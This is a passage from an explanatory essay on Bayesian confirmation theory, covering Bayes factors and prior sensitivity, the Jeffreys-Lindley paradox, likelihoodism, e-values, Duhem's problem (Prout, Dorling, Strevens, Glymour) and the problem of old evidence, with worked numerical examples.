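The weights also change as evidence comes in. Suppose we start with 80:20, so that the pigment supports Antwerp by a factor of 1.5. The pigment is much more common in Ghent, so finding it shifts the weights to 40:60. Suppose the canvas also has an unusual weave, which the three workshops used in the same proportions as the pigment and independently of it. The weave now has an average probability of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4 if the painting is not from Antwerp, so its factor for Antwerp is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The weave therefore counts against Antwerp, although the pigment counted in favour and the two clues are equally probable for each workshop.

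### The catch-all

In practice, "not from Antwerp" also covers workshops that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this remainder the *catch-all* hypothesis. It has no definite likelihood, because we cannot work out how often an unknown workshop used the pigment. Suppose we give the unknown workshops 20% of the probability that the painting is not from Antwerp, and divide the other 80% between Bruges and Ghent in the ratio 80:20. The factor for Antwerp could then be anything from about 1.9 down to 0.83, depending on how common the pigment was in the unknown workshops.

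The problem is worse for scientific theories. In 1919 Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured how much the Sun bends starlight, and the result agreed with Einstein's general theory of relativity. To calculate a Bayes factor for that theory against its negation, we would need the probability of the measurement if the theory is false. That probability depends on every other possible theory of gravity, including those nobody has formulated.

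Most statisticians therefore compare only the models they have. Mattei quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's warning that probability theory lacks "the creative imagination to invent new hypotheses for us", and adds that a model with a posterior probability near 1 may just be less useless than the others. Mattei reads a model's posterior probability as the probability that it is the most useful one in the set. This is a sensible way to use the mathematics, but it makes the list of models a background assumption.

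### The spread of the prior

A hypothesis such as "the drug has some effect" is composite, so its likelihood depends on how we weight the possible effects. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, and we measure each patient's change on a scale where changes have a standard deviation of 1. The average change is 0.196, with a standard error of 0.1. The result is therefore 1.96 standard errors from zero (z = 1.96), just enough for a significance test to reject "no effect" at the usual 5% level.

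We want to compare the *null hypothesis* that the average effect is exactly zero with the alternative that it isn't. A common choice is to give the possible effects a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, which we can call the prior spread. For n patients, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is then

√(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

| Prior spread τ | Factor for the null | Factor for the alternative |
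|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 0.07 |

The same data count against the null if we expect effects of around 0.1, but strongly favour it if we expect effects of around 10. With a spread of 10, about 97% of the alternative's probability goes to effects more than 0.4 away from zero, which fit the data badly. The effects that fit well, near 0.2, get so little weight that they hardly raise the alternative's average likelihood.

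Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that for any result significant at the 5% level in this kind of problem, the Bayes factor favours the null under one prior spread and the alternative under another. In the drug trial, the direction changes at a spread of about 0.65.

This is less worrying when the result is strong. Evans considers a result with z = 5, for which the p-value is below one in a million, and points out that the Bayes factor for the null still grows without limit as the prior gets wider. But with 100 patients, the prior's spread would have to be about 27,000 for the factor to favour the null. Nobody would choose such a prior for a drug whose effects vary by about 1 from person to person. When z = 1.96, however, spreads of 0.5 and 1 are both reasonable, and the factor favours the null with one and the alternative with the other.

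### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Dennis Lindley made a related problem famous in 1957, though Harold Jeffreys had noticed it earlier. If the prior spread stays at 1 and the result stays at z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null rises from 1.5 with 100 patients to 14.7 with 10,000 and about 147 with a million. The p-value is 5% each time, so a significance test rejects the null in all three trials, while the Bayes factor increasingly supports the null.

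This looks less paradoxical if we work out the averages. In a trial with a million patients, z = 1.96 means an average change of only 0.002. That result would be slightly surprising if the effect were exactly zero, but far more surprising under almost all the effects that the alternative allows. Evans adds that a significance test ignores whether a difference is big enough to matter. If the investigators don't care about effects below 0.01, a result of 0.002 shows that the null is true for practical purposes.

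The paradox also shows that a vague prior is not neutral. People often choose a very wide prior to avoid favouring any particular effect. This does little harm when we estimate a single quantity, because the data soon outweigh the prior. But when we compare hypotheses, a very wide prior favours the simpler one, and Mattei warns that in the extreme case the simpler one is preferred regardless of the data.

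Evans recommends a prior just wide enough to cover the values the quantity could really have, and then enough data to keep the risk of misleading evidence low. Suppose the drug's true effect is 0.3 and an effect of this size matters. With 100 patients and a prior spread of 10, there is about a 51% chance that the evidence will favour the null. With a spread of 1, the chance is 20%. If we keep the spread of 10 but test 400 patients, the chance drops to about 0.3%. We can therefore calculate before the trial whether a spread will bias the result, but these calculations don't determine which spread is right.

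### Default priors, ranges and bounds

Some statisticians address this dependence by agreeing on a default prior. For a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, Jeffreys proposed a Cauchy distribution, which is like a normal distribution but gives more weight to extreme values. Someone must still choose its scale. Other methods use part of the data to turn a vague prior into a more definite one and calculate the Bayes factor from the rest. The result may then depend on how we divide the data. Default priors can also make the Bayes factor depend on the experimenter's plans again. Chugg and colleagues note that some formal rules for choosing a prior depend on when the experiment will stop.

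Another response is to try many priors and report all the results. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the robust Bayesian version, in which we specify a class of plausible priors and find the resulting range of Bayes factors. For spreads from 0.1 to 1, the drug trial's factor for the null ranges from 0.47 to 1.5, so whether the data favor the null depends on the prior. If z had been 3, the range would have been 0.05 to 0.15, and the data would have counted against the null by a factor of about 7 to 18 on every prior in the class. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) similarly replaces the single Bayes factor with a continuous summary of the factors from many priors.

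The Bayes factor against the null has an upper limit that holds for every prior, normal or not. The likelihood of a composite hypothesis is an average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by the prior, so it can't exceed the likelihood of the best-fitting member. In the drug trial, the best-fitting member is an effect of 0.196, which fits the data exp(z²/2) times as well as an effect of zero. With z = 1.96, the limit is therefore about 6.8. The factor in favor of the null has no such limit.

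Reporting a range shows where the dependence on priors matters, though it does not remove it. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis* also observes that different priors encode different hypotheses. "The drug has an effect, probably of around 0.1" and "the drug has an effect, probably of around 10" are different claims, so it is not surprising that one does better against the null than the other. On this view, the problem of how widely to spread the prior is another case of the problem of choosing a rival hypothesis. This is right if the investigators have a theory that predicts the size of the effect, but often they only wanted to know whether there is an effect.

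### Likelihoodism

Elliott Sober and the statistician Richard Royall avoid both averages and the catch-all by giving up the comparison with not-H. Their view, *likelihoodism*, rests on the *law of likelihood*: E favours H₁ over H₂ exactly when E is more probable given H₁ than given H₂, and the ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly. Support is then a relation between the evidence and two hypotheses. A likelihoodist will say that the pigment favours Antwerp over Bruges by a factor of 3 and Ghent over Antwerp by a factor of 2. They will add that, without objective weights for the rivals, there is no further fact about whether the pigment supports Antwerp.

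Sober argues that some of the greatest achievements in science fit this pattern. According to *QUOL*, a paper on a qualitative form of likelihoodism, his examples include Darwin's case for common ancestry and Eddington's measurement, which favoured Einstein's theory over a specific rival. *QUOL* also questions whether likelihoods are always more objective than priors, since people sometimes disagree about likelihoods and sometimes agree about priors that come from historical data. In the medical example, the 1% prior could come from hospital records, as the test's error rates did.

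Likelihoodism has difficulty with composite hypotheses. One option is to represent each by its best-fitting member, but some effect always fits the drug data at least as well as zero does, so this method could never favour "no effect" over "some effect". Evans points out that the method can also change an estimate when we have learned nothing new. Suppose ten measurements come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and their squares add up to 40. The best-fitting variance is 40/10 = 4. If we also want to predict ten future measurements, and replace these unknowns with their best-fitting values too, those values are all zero and the best-fitting variance falls to 40/20 = 2. Averaging over the future measurements instead would keep the estimate at 4, and it needs no prior, because the model gives their probabilities for each possible variance. But to predict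 the measurements by averaging over the variance, we would need a probability distribution for the variance, the sort of prior likelihoodists wanted to avoid.

Fitelson objects to the law of likelihood itself. Someone draws a card at random from a full deck, and we learn that it is a spade. The probability of learning this is 1 if the card is the ace of spades, but only 1/2 if the card is black. The law of likelihood therefore implies that the evidence favours "it is the ace of spades" over "it is black". But the evidence proves that the card is black, and leaves a probability of only 1/13 that it is the ace of spades.

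A likelihoodist can reply that the two hypotheses are not rivals, since the ace of spades is black, and can restrict the law of likelihood to hypotheses that cannot both be true. This restriction is well motivated. If H₁ and H₂ are incompatible and we add "one of these two hypotheses is true" to the background K, then E supports H₁ in the relevance sense exactly when the law favours H₁ over H₂. Choosing which rival to compare with H₁ therefore amounts to choosing a background.

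The restriction does not remove every conflict with other measures of support. Suppose a painting has a 1% prior probability of coming from Antwerp, 90% of coming from Bruges and 9% of coming from Ghent. Its type of varnish appears on 90% of paintings from Antwerp, 89% of those from Bruges and none of those from Ghent. By the law of likelihood, the varnish slightly favours Antwerp over Bruges. But it raises the probability of Bruges from 90% to 99%. The Bayes factor for Bruges against its negation is 9.9, while the factor for Antwerp against its negation is only 1.1. Almost all the support for Bruges comes from ruling out Ghent, which does not help us decide between Bruges and Antwerp.

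Philosophers call evidence for one hypothesis *rather than* another "contrastive confirmation". Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive Confirmation*, compares four probabilistic accounts of it and concludes that the law of likelihood is the best. The varnish example suggests why. If we want to know whether the painting comes from Antwerp rather than Bruges, the varnish's absence from Ghent is irrelevant, and of the four accounts only the law of likelihood leaves Ghent out. But Ghent does matter if we want to know how well the varnish supports Bruges.

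Some philosophers have looked for a weaker principle that both sides could accept. The *Weak Law of Likelihood* says that E favours H₁ over H₂ if E is more probable given H₁ than given H₂ *and* no more probable given not-H₁ than given not-H₂. The principle gives no verdict in the card example. But its second condition uses the likelihoods of negations, so it brings back the catch-all. It isn't quite common ground either, since in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* Festa and Cevolani construct a measure of relevance that violates it.

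Critics also complain that likelihoodism cannot guide belief. A doctor who learns only that a positive result is 18 times as probable with the disease as without it cannot tell whether the patient probably has the disease. In *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, Tokhadze (2022) responds to Greg Gandenberger's version of this objection, the most detailed one, and argues that a broadly likelihoodist approach can guide *comparative* belief even when no well-grounded priors are available. That would help someone choosing between two hypotheses, but a doctor deciding whether to operate still needs to know how common the disease is.

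### E-values

Over the past few years, statisticians have developed another measure of evidence, the *e-value*, which does not require a stated rival. An e-value is the payout from a $1 bet against a hypothesis. The payout depends on the data, is never negative, and must average at most $1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, for instance, the chance of receiving $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the average payout above $1.

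Turing observed that the average Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. In Good's example of the die, a six gave a factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other number gave 4/5. These factors are the returns on an acceptable bet against the hypothesis that the die is fair, because they average 1 if it is fair. Any Bayes factor against a single precise hypothesis is an e-value for the same reason.

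A Bayes factor against a *composite* hypothesis need not be an e-value. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 50%, and the rival is that it is 80%. If we weight 20% and 50% equally, heads has a probability of 0.35 on the hypothesis, so the Bayes factor for the rival is 0.8/0.35, or 2.29, after heads and 0.2/0.65, or 0.31, after tails. If the chance is really 50%, the average factor is 1.30, so someone who bet on these terms would make money on average even though the hypothesis is true. An e-value must average at most 1 in *every* case that the hypothesis covers. If we put all the weight on 50%, the factors become 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1 if the chance is 50% and 0.64 if it is 20%, so they are e-values.

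Researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, much as a gambler stakes earlier winnings again. Chugg and colleagues contrast this with a clinical trial of 50 patients that gives a promising p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. The researchers cannot combine the results with the usual p-value methods, because those assume that the second study would have gone ahead whatever the first one found. If the boss would have paid for more patients after some other result, the original p-value is no longer valid even if the trial stops at 50. E-values avoid the problem because the limit on average winnings holds whenever the gambler decides to quit.

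Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics. The table gives their verdicts on six of the criteria.

| | P-value | Likelihood ratio of two precise hypotheses | Bayes factor with personal priors | E-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same for every analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Works for composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
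| Can count against one hypothesis without a stated rival | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limits how often it misleads in the long run | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does not depend on why the study stopped | No | Yes | Yes | Some do not |
| Never gives a hypothesis more support than its consequences | No | Does not apply | No | Some never do |

No single e-value meets all 21 criteria, but for each criterion there is some e-value that meets it at least partly. Among measures that can handle composite hypotheses, e-values as a class meet the most. Chugg and colleagues warn against judging measures by how many criteria they meet, because the criteria aren't equally important and the schools disagree about which matter. The criterion in the last row, for example, is Lavine and Schervish's rule, which is false for support in the relevance sense.

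Evans objects that e-values do not express evidence *in favour* of a hypothesis, and that the threshold for rejecting a hypothesis is arbitrary. Chugg and colleagues mostly accept the first objection. A gambler who always gets the $1 stake back has an e-value of 1 whatever the data are, so a low e-value may only mean that the bet was poor. The second objection applies to any graded measure used to make decisions, including the Bayes factor.

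E-values still depend on the choice of bet. In the drug trial, the null is precise, so the factors of 1.8, 0.67 and 0.07 for the alternative are all e-values. All three carry the same guarantee against false alarms, so that guarantee gives no reason to prefer one to another. Similarly, the bet on sixes would tend to lose money on a die loaded to show ones. Any bet in effect tests for particular departures from the hypothesis, and mathematically it amounts to a likelihood ratio against an implicit rival.

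That rival need not be a serious theory. In one example, Chugg and colleagues test whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with an ordinary zip program. If the program shortens 1,000 bits to 990, the e-value is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because random bits would compress that much at most one time in 1,024. This is strong evidence that the bits are not independent tosses of a fair coin, but not that they came from the probability distribution implicit in the zip program, which nobody believes in. So we can have evidence against a hypothesis without evidence for any particular alternative. The e-value also does not show which part of the hypothesis is wrong, since a biased coin and a fair coin whose tosses influence one another would both produce strings that compress.

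## How evidence bears on a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions

According to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, a failed prediction in physics never shows by itself which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Boge (2025), in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, quotes Duhem's claim that we "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test".

Newton's laws predict the path of Uranus only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as a list of the other bodies that pull on it. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. This meant only that at least one of the laws or auxiliary assumptions was false. Two astronomers kept the laws and added an unseen planet to the list, which led to the discovery of Neptune.

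Duhem limited his claim to physics. W. V. Quine extended it in 1951 to everything we believe, arguing that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". He held that we can keep any statement if we change enough others, and that any statement, even a law of logic, can be revised. Duhem was probably wrong to stop at physics. Boge points out that geologists need electromagnetic theory to interpret magnetic stripes on the sea floor as evidence that the continents move.

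Scientists may be able to do more than guess where the fault lies. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish the logical form of the problem from an epistemic form, in which scientists also know something about how doubtful each assumption is. Bayesians try to solve the epistemic form by giving each assumption a probability.

### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

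In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that hydrogen is the building block of all the other elements, which would make their atomic weights whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight should have been 36, but chemists measured 35.83. Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson blamed the measurement. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) describes how Howson and Urbach defended them, using a method that the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979.

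Let H be Prout's hypothesis, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that the techniques and chemicals were good enough to give an accurate figure. Howson and Urbach assigned chemists like Prout a credence of 0.9 in H and 0.6 in A, and treated H and A as independent. If both are true, a reading of 35.83 is impossible. If H is false, the weight could lie anywhere between two whole numbers, so any particular reading to two decimal places has a probability of about 0.01. If H is true and the measurement is faulty, we might expect readings to cluster around 36, so 35.83 is a little more probable, say 0.02.

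| | Prior | Probability of 35.83 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H and not-A | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| Not-H and A | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

Credence in Prout's hypothesis falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while credence in the auxiliary assumption drops from 0.6 to 0.073. On these figures, Prout and Thomson were right to blame the measurement.

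Other priors move the blame:

| Prior of H | Prior of A | Posterior of H | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

A chemist who doubted Prout's hypothesis and trusted the laboratory measurements, as in the fourth row, should have blamed the hypothesis. Many chemists on the Continent were sceptical of it from the start.

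In the last row, the failed prediction raises the probability of Prout's hypothesis. With these likelihoods, the Bayes factor for H is 2 × (1 − P(A)), so the reading lowers the probability of H for anyone who thinks the measurement is probably accurate and raises it for anyone who thinks it probably isn't. Two chemists who agree on every likelihood in the first table can therefore disagree about whether the reading supports H or counts against it, as Ruth and Sam did.

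Prout turned out to be wrong, but in a way neither side expected. Natural chlorine has an average weight of about 35.45 because it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Chemists had assumed that all atoms of an element weigh the same. The calculation can't single out an assumption like this until someone thinks of it and gives it its own probability.

Critics also complain that the priors are made up. Hartmann (2024) recalls that Deborah Mayo mockingly called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem", as if the task were to find numbers that give the answer we already know. The method was meant to improve on Imre Lakatos's account of how scientists protect their main theories, but Hartmann, himself a Bayesian, doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos. The complaint is fair for the Prout example, where modest changes to the priors reverse the result, but Dorling's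 own example is less sensitive to them.

### How well the rivals cope

In Dorling's example, the Moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

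Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, again starts with probabilities of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption, here that tidal friction and similar effects don't matter. If they do matter, the observation is equally probable whether Newton or a rival is right. If they don't, the observation refutes Newton's theory and nearly all its rivals. Dorling estimates that, of the credence astronomers gave to the rivals, only 2% would have gone to theories that could explain the observation. The posteriors are 0.897 for Newton's theory and 0.003 for the auxiliary assumption.

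If we swap the priors, so that Newton's theory has 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption 0.9, the posteriors are 0.56 and 0.067. The evidence still counts mainly against the auxiliary assumption, even though it was much more probable beforehand. The same swap in the chlorine case gave 0.23 and 0.69. The results differ because the rivals to Prout's hypothesis could accommodate an accurate reading of 35.83 fairly well, while the rivals to Newton's theory accommodated the evidence almost as poorly as Newton's theory did. Dorling concludes that how well the rivals accommodate the evidence usually matters more than which assumption was more probable beforehand.

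The method also explains why astronomers treated Laplace's result as strong support for Newton's theory but were little troubled when it was overturned. *The Duhem Problem* reports that credence in the theory would have risen to 0.996 if Laplace had been right. His success would have multiplied the odds by about 30, while his failure multiplied them by 0.97. Dorling puts the chance of hitting the right figure by luck at 1 in 20, which is why a correct prediction would have raised the odds so much. When the prediction fails, every remaining explanation has to rely on the same luck, so the factor cancels out.

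A failed prediction damages a theory more when rival theories made the actual outcome probable. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. Dorling argues that the failure of this prediction severely damaged Marx's theory because nearly every rival theory led people to expect rising living standards.

*The Duhem Problem* objects that the method fails where we need it most, in a contest between two major theories. The calculation still works there, but its result depends on what the rival theory predicts, which in turn depends on the rival's own auxiliary assumptions. If we also allow for theories that nobody has thought of, we need a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis that one of them is true.

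### A general rule for sharing blame

Strevens is dissatisfied with a solution that only works out what a person's priors happen to imply. He looks for a rule that covers many cases, and gets one by assuming that the evidence affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. Then

new P(H) = P(H) × [1 − P(A | H)] / [1 − P(A | H) × P(H)].

The same formula applies to A, with the letters exchanged. It implies that a failed prediction always lowers the probabilities of both the hypothesis and A, and that the drop is, roughly speaking, larger for the less probable one.

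Strevens uses the rule to separate good rescues of a theory from bad ones. Astronomers were nearly certain of Newton's laws and less certain that they had found every planet, so when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they were right to doubt their list of planets rather than the laws. Few changes to the list other than adding a planet would have explained the path, so most of the probability taken from the old list went to the hypothesis of a new planet. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed in *Worlds in Collision* that comets passing close to the Earth had caused the disasters of ancient myth. When critics asked why there were so few records of worldwide upheaval, he proposed that humanity had repressed the memory. His theory was much less probable than the assumption that people would remember such events, so the scarcity of records should have counted against the theory.

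Strevens admits that Velikovsky may have seen it differently. If Velikovsky was more confident in his claims about comets than in the reliability of human memory, then his rescue of those claims was reasonable under the rule. Gershman (2019) applies the Bayesian treatment of auxiliary assumptions more generally to people's resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists commonly regard as a flaw in reasoning.

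Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. For the formula to hold for both H and A, the evidence must be equally probable given H without A, A without H, and neither. This rules out differences in how well the rivals account for the evidence, which Dorling thought mattered most.

In the chlorine case, the formula's error is modest. It gives 0.78 for Prout and 0.13 for the auxiliary assumption, instead of 0.88 and 0.07. But in the Moon case with the priors swapped, it gives Newton 0.13 and the auxiliary assumption 0.78, where Dorling's calculation gives 0.56 and 0.067, so the two methods disagree about which is probably false. Strevens offers the rule only for cases in which the evidence has no other bearing on H, and thinks that Uranus was approximately such a case. But we can't recognise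 such a case without already knowing how well the rivals would have predicted the evidence.

### Testing a hypothesis relative to a theory

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour wanted to show how evidence can bear on one part of a theory without using prior probabilities. He proposed that data test a hypothesis *relative to a theory*. We use the theory to calculate, from the data, the quantities the hypothesis mentions. The data support the hypothesis if these values fit it and if other possible data would have led, by the same calculation, to values that conflict with it.

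Take the law that for a sealed sample of gas, pressure times volume equals a constant, k, times temperature. We can't measure k directly, but if the pressure is 100 kilopascals, the volume 2 litres and the temperature 250 kelvin, the law implies that k is 0.8. We then heat the gas in the same container until the pressure reaches 150 kilopascals, and the thermometer reads 375 kelvin. These readings fit the law, since 150 × 2 = 0.8 × 375. Glymour called this *bootstrapping*, because the law is used in its own test. The test isn't trivial, since a reading of 350 kelvin would not have fitted the law.

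Bootstrapping also helps with Duhem's problem. If a hypothesis fails several tests that each rely on different parts of the theory, we have reason to suspect the hypothesis. This gives scientists a reason to seek varied evidence.

Glymour adopted Hempel's account of what it is for data to fit a hypothesis, and critics thought his theory shared its problems. Green emeralds observed so far still fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". In 1983 David Christensen showed that Glymour's theory could also count evidence as supporting an unrelated hypothesis. Suppose a theory says that all ravens are black and that all ravens have souls. It follows that a raven is black if and only if it has a soul. We can then infer from a raven's blackness that it has a soul, and we would have inferred from a white raven that it had none. So by Glymour's original definition, black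 ravens support the claim that all ravens have souls. Glymour added further conditions, and Christensen answered that the difficulty remained.

A Bayesian would accept the inference from colour to souls only if the link between them belonged in K. Here the theory contains the link only because it already contains both claims, so someone who doubts that ravens have souls has no reason to accept the link. With Glymour's account, we can see which assumptions each test uses, but not whether to trust them.

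### Partly reliable instruments

The most common auxiliary assumption is that an instrument works. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat this as another hypothesis whose probability changes along with H's. In a simple version of their model, the instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports correctly whether H is true. Otherwise its reports are random, and each is positive with probability s whether or not H is true.

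Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it gives a positive report only when H is true. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive report 10% of the time, whether or not H is true. A positive report then has a probability of 0.28 if H is true and 0.08 if H is false, a Bayes factor of 3.5. If H started at 50%, the report raises it to 78% and raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 56%. But if H started at 1%, the same report raises it to only about 3% and lowers the probability that the instrument is reliable to about 2%, because a reliable instrument would then be less likely than an unreliable one to give a positive report.

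Bovens and Hartmann proved that two positive reports from one instrument can support a hypothesis more strongly than one report from each of two independent instruments, contrary to what we might expect. With the figures above, the two reports from one instrument have a combined Bayes factor of 26, while those from independent instruments have a combined factor of 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25.

This happens because an unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only once in 100 times, so the second report is strong evidence that the instrument works. If H started at 50%, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises to 93% when one instrument gives both reports, but only to 66% for each of two separate instruments. Let r be the prior probability that an instrument is reliable, and s the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. In this version of the model,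 repeating the test on one instrument supports H more strongly whenever (1 − r) × (1 − s) is more than 1/2. If s is 0.5 instead of 0.1, two instruments give stronger support, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 compared with 2 for one instrument.

The result depends on how we expect instruments to fail. Suppose that an unreliable instrument sticks and gives the same report every time, with a 10% chance that this report is "positive". A second report from the same instrument then adds nothing, so its two reports together have a factor of 3.5. Reports from two separate instruments are again much stronger, with a factor of 12.25. So we need background knowledge even to say whether varied evidence is stronger than repeated evidence.

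### When support for a theory reaches its parts

Duhem's problem also arises when a prediction succeeds. Boge argues that successes often support a theory as a whole without supporting its parts, even before we consider auxiliary assumptions about instruments.

Boge's main example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which combines the claim that certain fields exist with the claim that certain equations relate them. The claim that the fields exist predicts nothing on its own about the current in a wire. The equations don't either until we say what their symbols stand for. He concludes that we can test either claim only by testing the whole theory.

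As the chess tournament showed, evidence can support a whole without supporting every part of it. Boge adds that this limits the support for the whole, because a theory can never be more probable than something it entails. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.3 and entails a claim with a probability of 0.4. If no evidence raises the claim's probability, the theory's probability can't rise above 0.4, however many successes the theory has.

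Boge sets two conditions for evidence that supports a theory to also support a particular part of it. He adopts the existing condition that the theory must need the part to make the evidence as probable as it does. He adds that there must be no rival theory that lacks the part and gains at least as much support from the same evidence. He thinks the history of science shows that such a rival usually exists. For example, quantum electrodynamics replaced Maxwell's classical fields with quantum ones and explains everything the older theory did.

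Some philosophers answer that we should believe only the parts that survive such changes, as Maxwell's equations did. Boge replies that the equations alone predict nothing, so the evidence for them would have to be their survival, which is a fact about the history of research, not an observation of electricity. He grants that this fact may raise their probability but doubts that this counts as confirmation. He prefers to say that we can *accept* the equations, meaning that we rely on them in our work, without believing them.

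Boge's added condition is too strict for support in the relevance sense. Suppose three theories are equally probable and only one of them includes classical fields. An experimental result rules out one of the others and is equally probable on the two that remain. The probability of classical fields rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the remaining rival gains just as much. His argument works better for firmness. Further results that are equally probable on both theories will leave the probability of classical fields at 1/2, however many there are. To raise it, we need an experiment that separates the two theories, or a prior that already favoured the one with classical fields.

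## Which background to use when the evidence is already known

A doctor who has a positive and a negative result for the same patient should not base the diagnosis on the positive one alone. According to the *principle of total evidence*, a person's credences should reflect everything they know. This is hard to object to as advice about what to believe. But if we also use those credences to measure support, so that the background K includes everything the person knows, nothing they already know can support anything.

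Clark Glymour made this point in *Theory and Evidence* using the orbit of Mercury. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the planet's closest point to the Sun, its *perihelion*, advances a little each century. Newton's theory accounted for most of this advance but not all. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Copernicus and Newton had also argued for their theories from observations and laws that astronomers already accepted.

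By 1915 the advance was certain, so its probability was 1. If we are certain of E, then P(H & E) is the same as P(H), and

P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

So E does not raise the probability of H. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Zahar raised it in 1973 as a difficulty for the view that a theory gains support only from what it predicts in advance.

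Suppose, using invented numbers, that general relativity has a probability of 0.2 before we take the advance of Mercury's perihelion into account. The advance has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. The Bayes factor is then 20, and the theory's probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83. An astronomer who has already taken the advance into account now gives it a probability of 1 whether or not the theory is true, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the theory's probability stays at 0.83.

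If support were relative to what a person now knows, evidence would stop supporting a theory as soon as the person learned that evidence. We therefore need a different background or probability function.

### Evidence that is nearly certain

One reply is that nobody is ever completely certain of an observation. Huber shows that this does not solve the problem, because measured support shrinks as certainty grows. In his example, a woman without her glasses thinks she sees her Scottish friend Stephen in a kilt. Her credence that he is wearing one is 0.6, and it rises to 0.9 when she puts on her glasses and looks again. "All Scots wear kilts" entails that Stephen is wearing a kilt, so we would expect his kilt to support that hypothesis more after the second look, but on most measures it supports it less.

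The same thing happens with Mercury. The table shows how the invented numbers change as an astronomer grows more confident of the advance, if nothing else affects their opinion of the theory.

| Credence in the advance | Credence in the theory | Credence in the theory given the advance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.833 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 1.7 |
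| 0.99 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1 |

David Christensen proposed a measure that does not shrink as E becomes more probable: the probability of H given E minus its probability given not-E. It equals 0.833 in each of the first four rows, because the theory would be false if there were no advance. But in the last row not-E has a probability of zero, so the measure has no clear value. Sprenger (2015) points out in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* that Glymour's problem is about this case.

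### The credences one would have had

Colin Howson's answer was to take E out of the background and ask how much learning it *would* change one's credence in H. He defended this approach against critics in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991). It works well for a simple statistical hypothesis. After seeing a coin land heads eight times in ten, we can still work out how probable that result was if the coin is fair and how probable if it is biased.

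It is harder to take Mercury's advance out of an astronomer's knowledge. The astronomer also knows what the textbooks report about Mercury and that the textbooks are accurate. Together these beliefs imply the advance, so we have to remove some of them too, and different choices about which to remove can give different credences.

It is also unclear what someone would have believed if they had not known E. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, notes that this counterfactual can be evaluated in several ways. An astronomer who had never heard of the advance of Mercury's perihelion might have been poorly trained, and so might have had odd opinions about gravity in general. Ellery Eells added that knowing E may once have saved the person's life, so that without it they would be dead and have no credences at all.

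Eells's example counts only against a literal reading of Howson. We can set a fact aside in an argument without working out how our lives would have gone if we had not known it. But then we are no longer describing the credences the person would really have had, so we need another way to decide what the credences should be.

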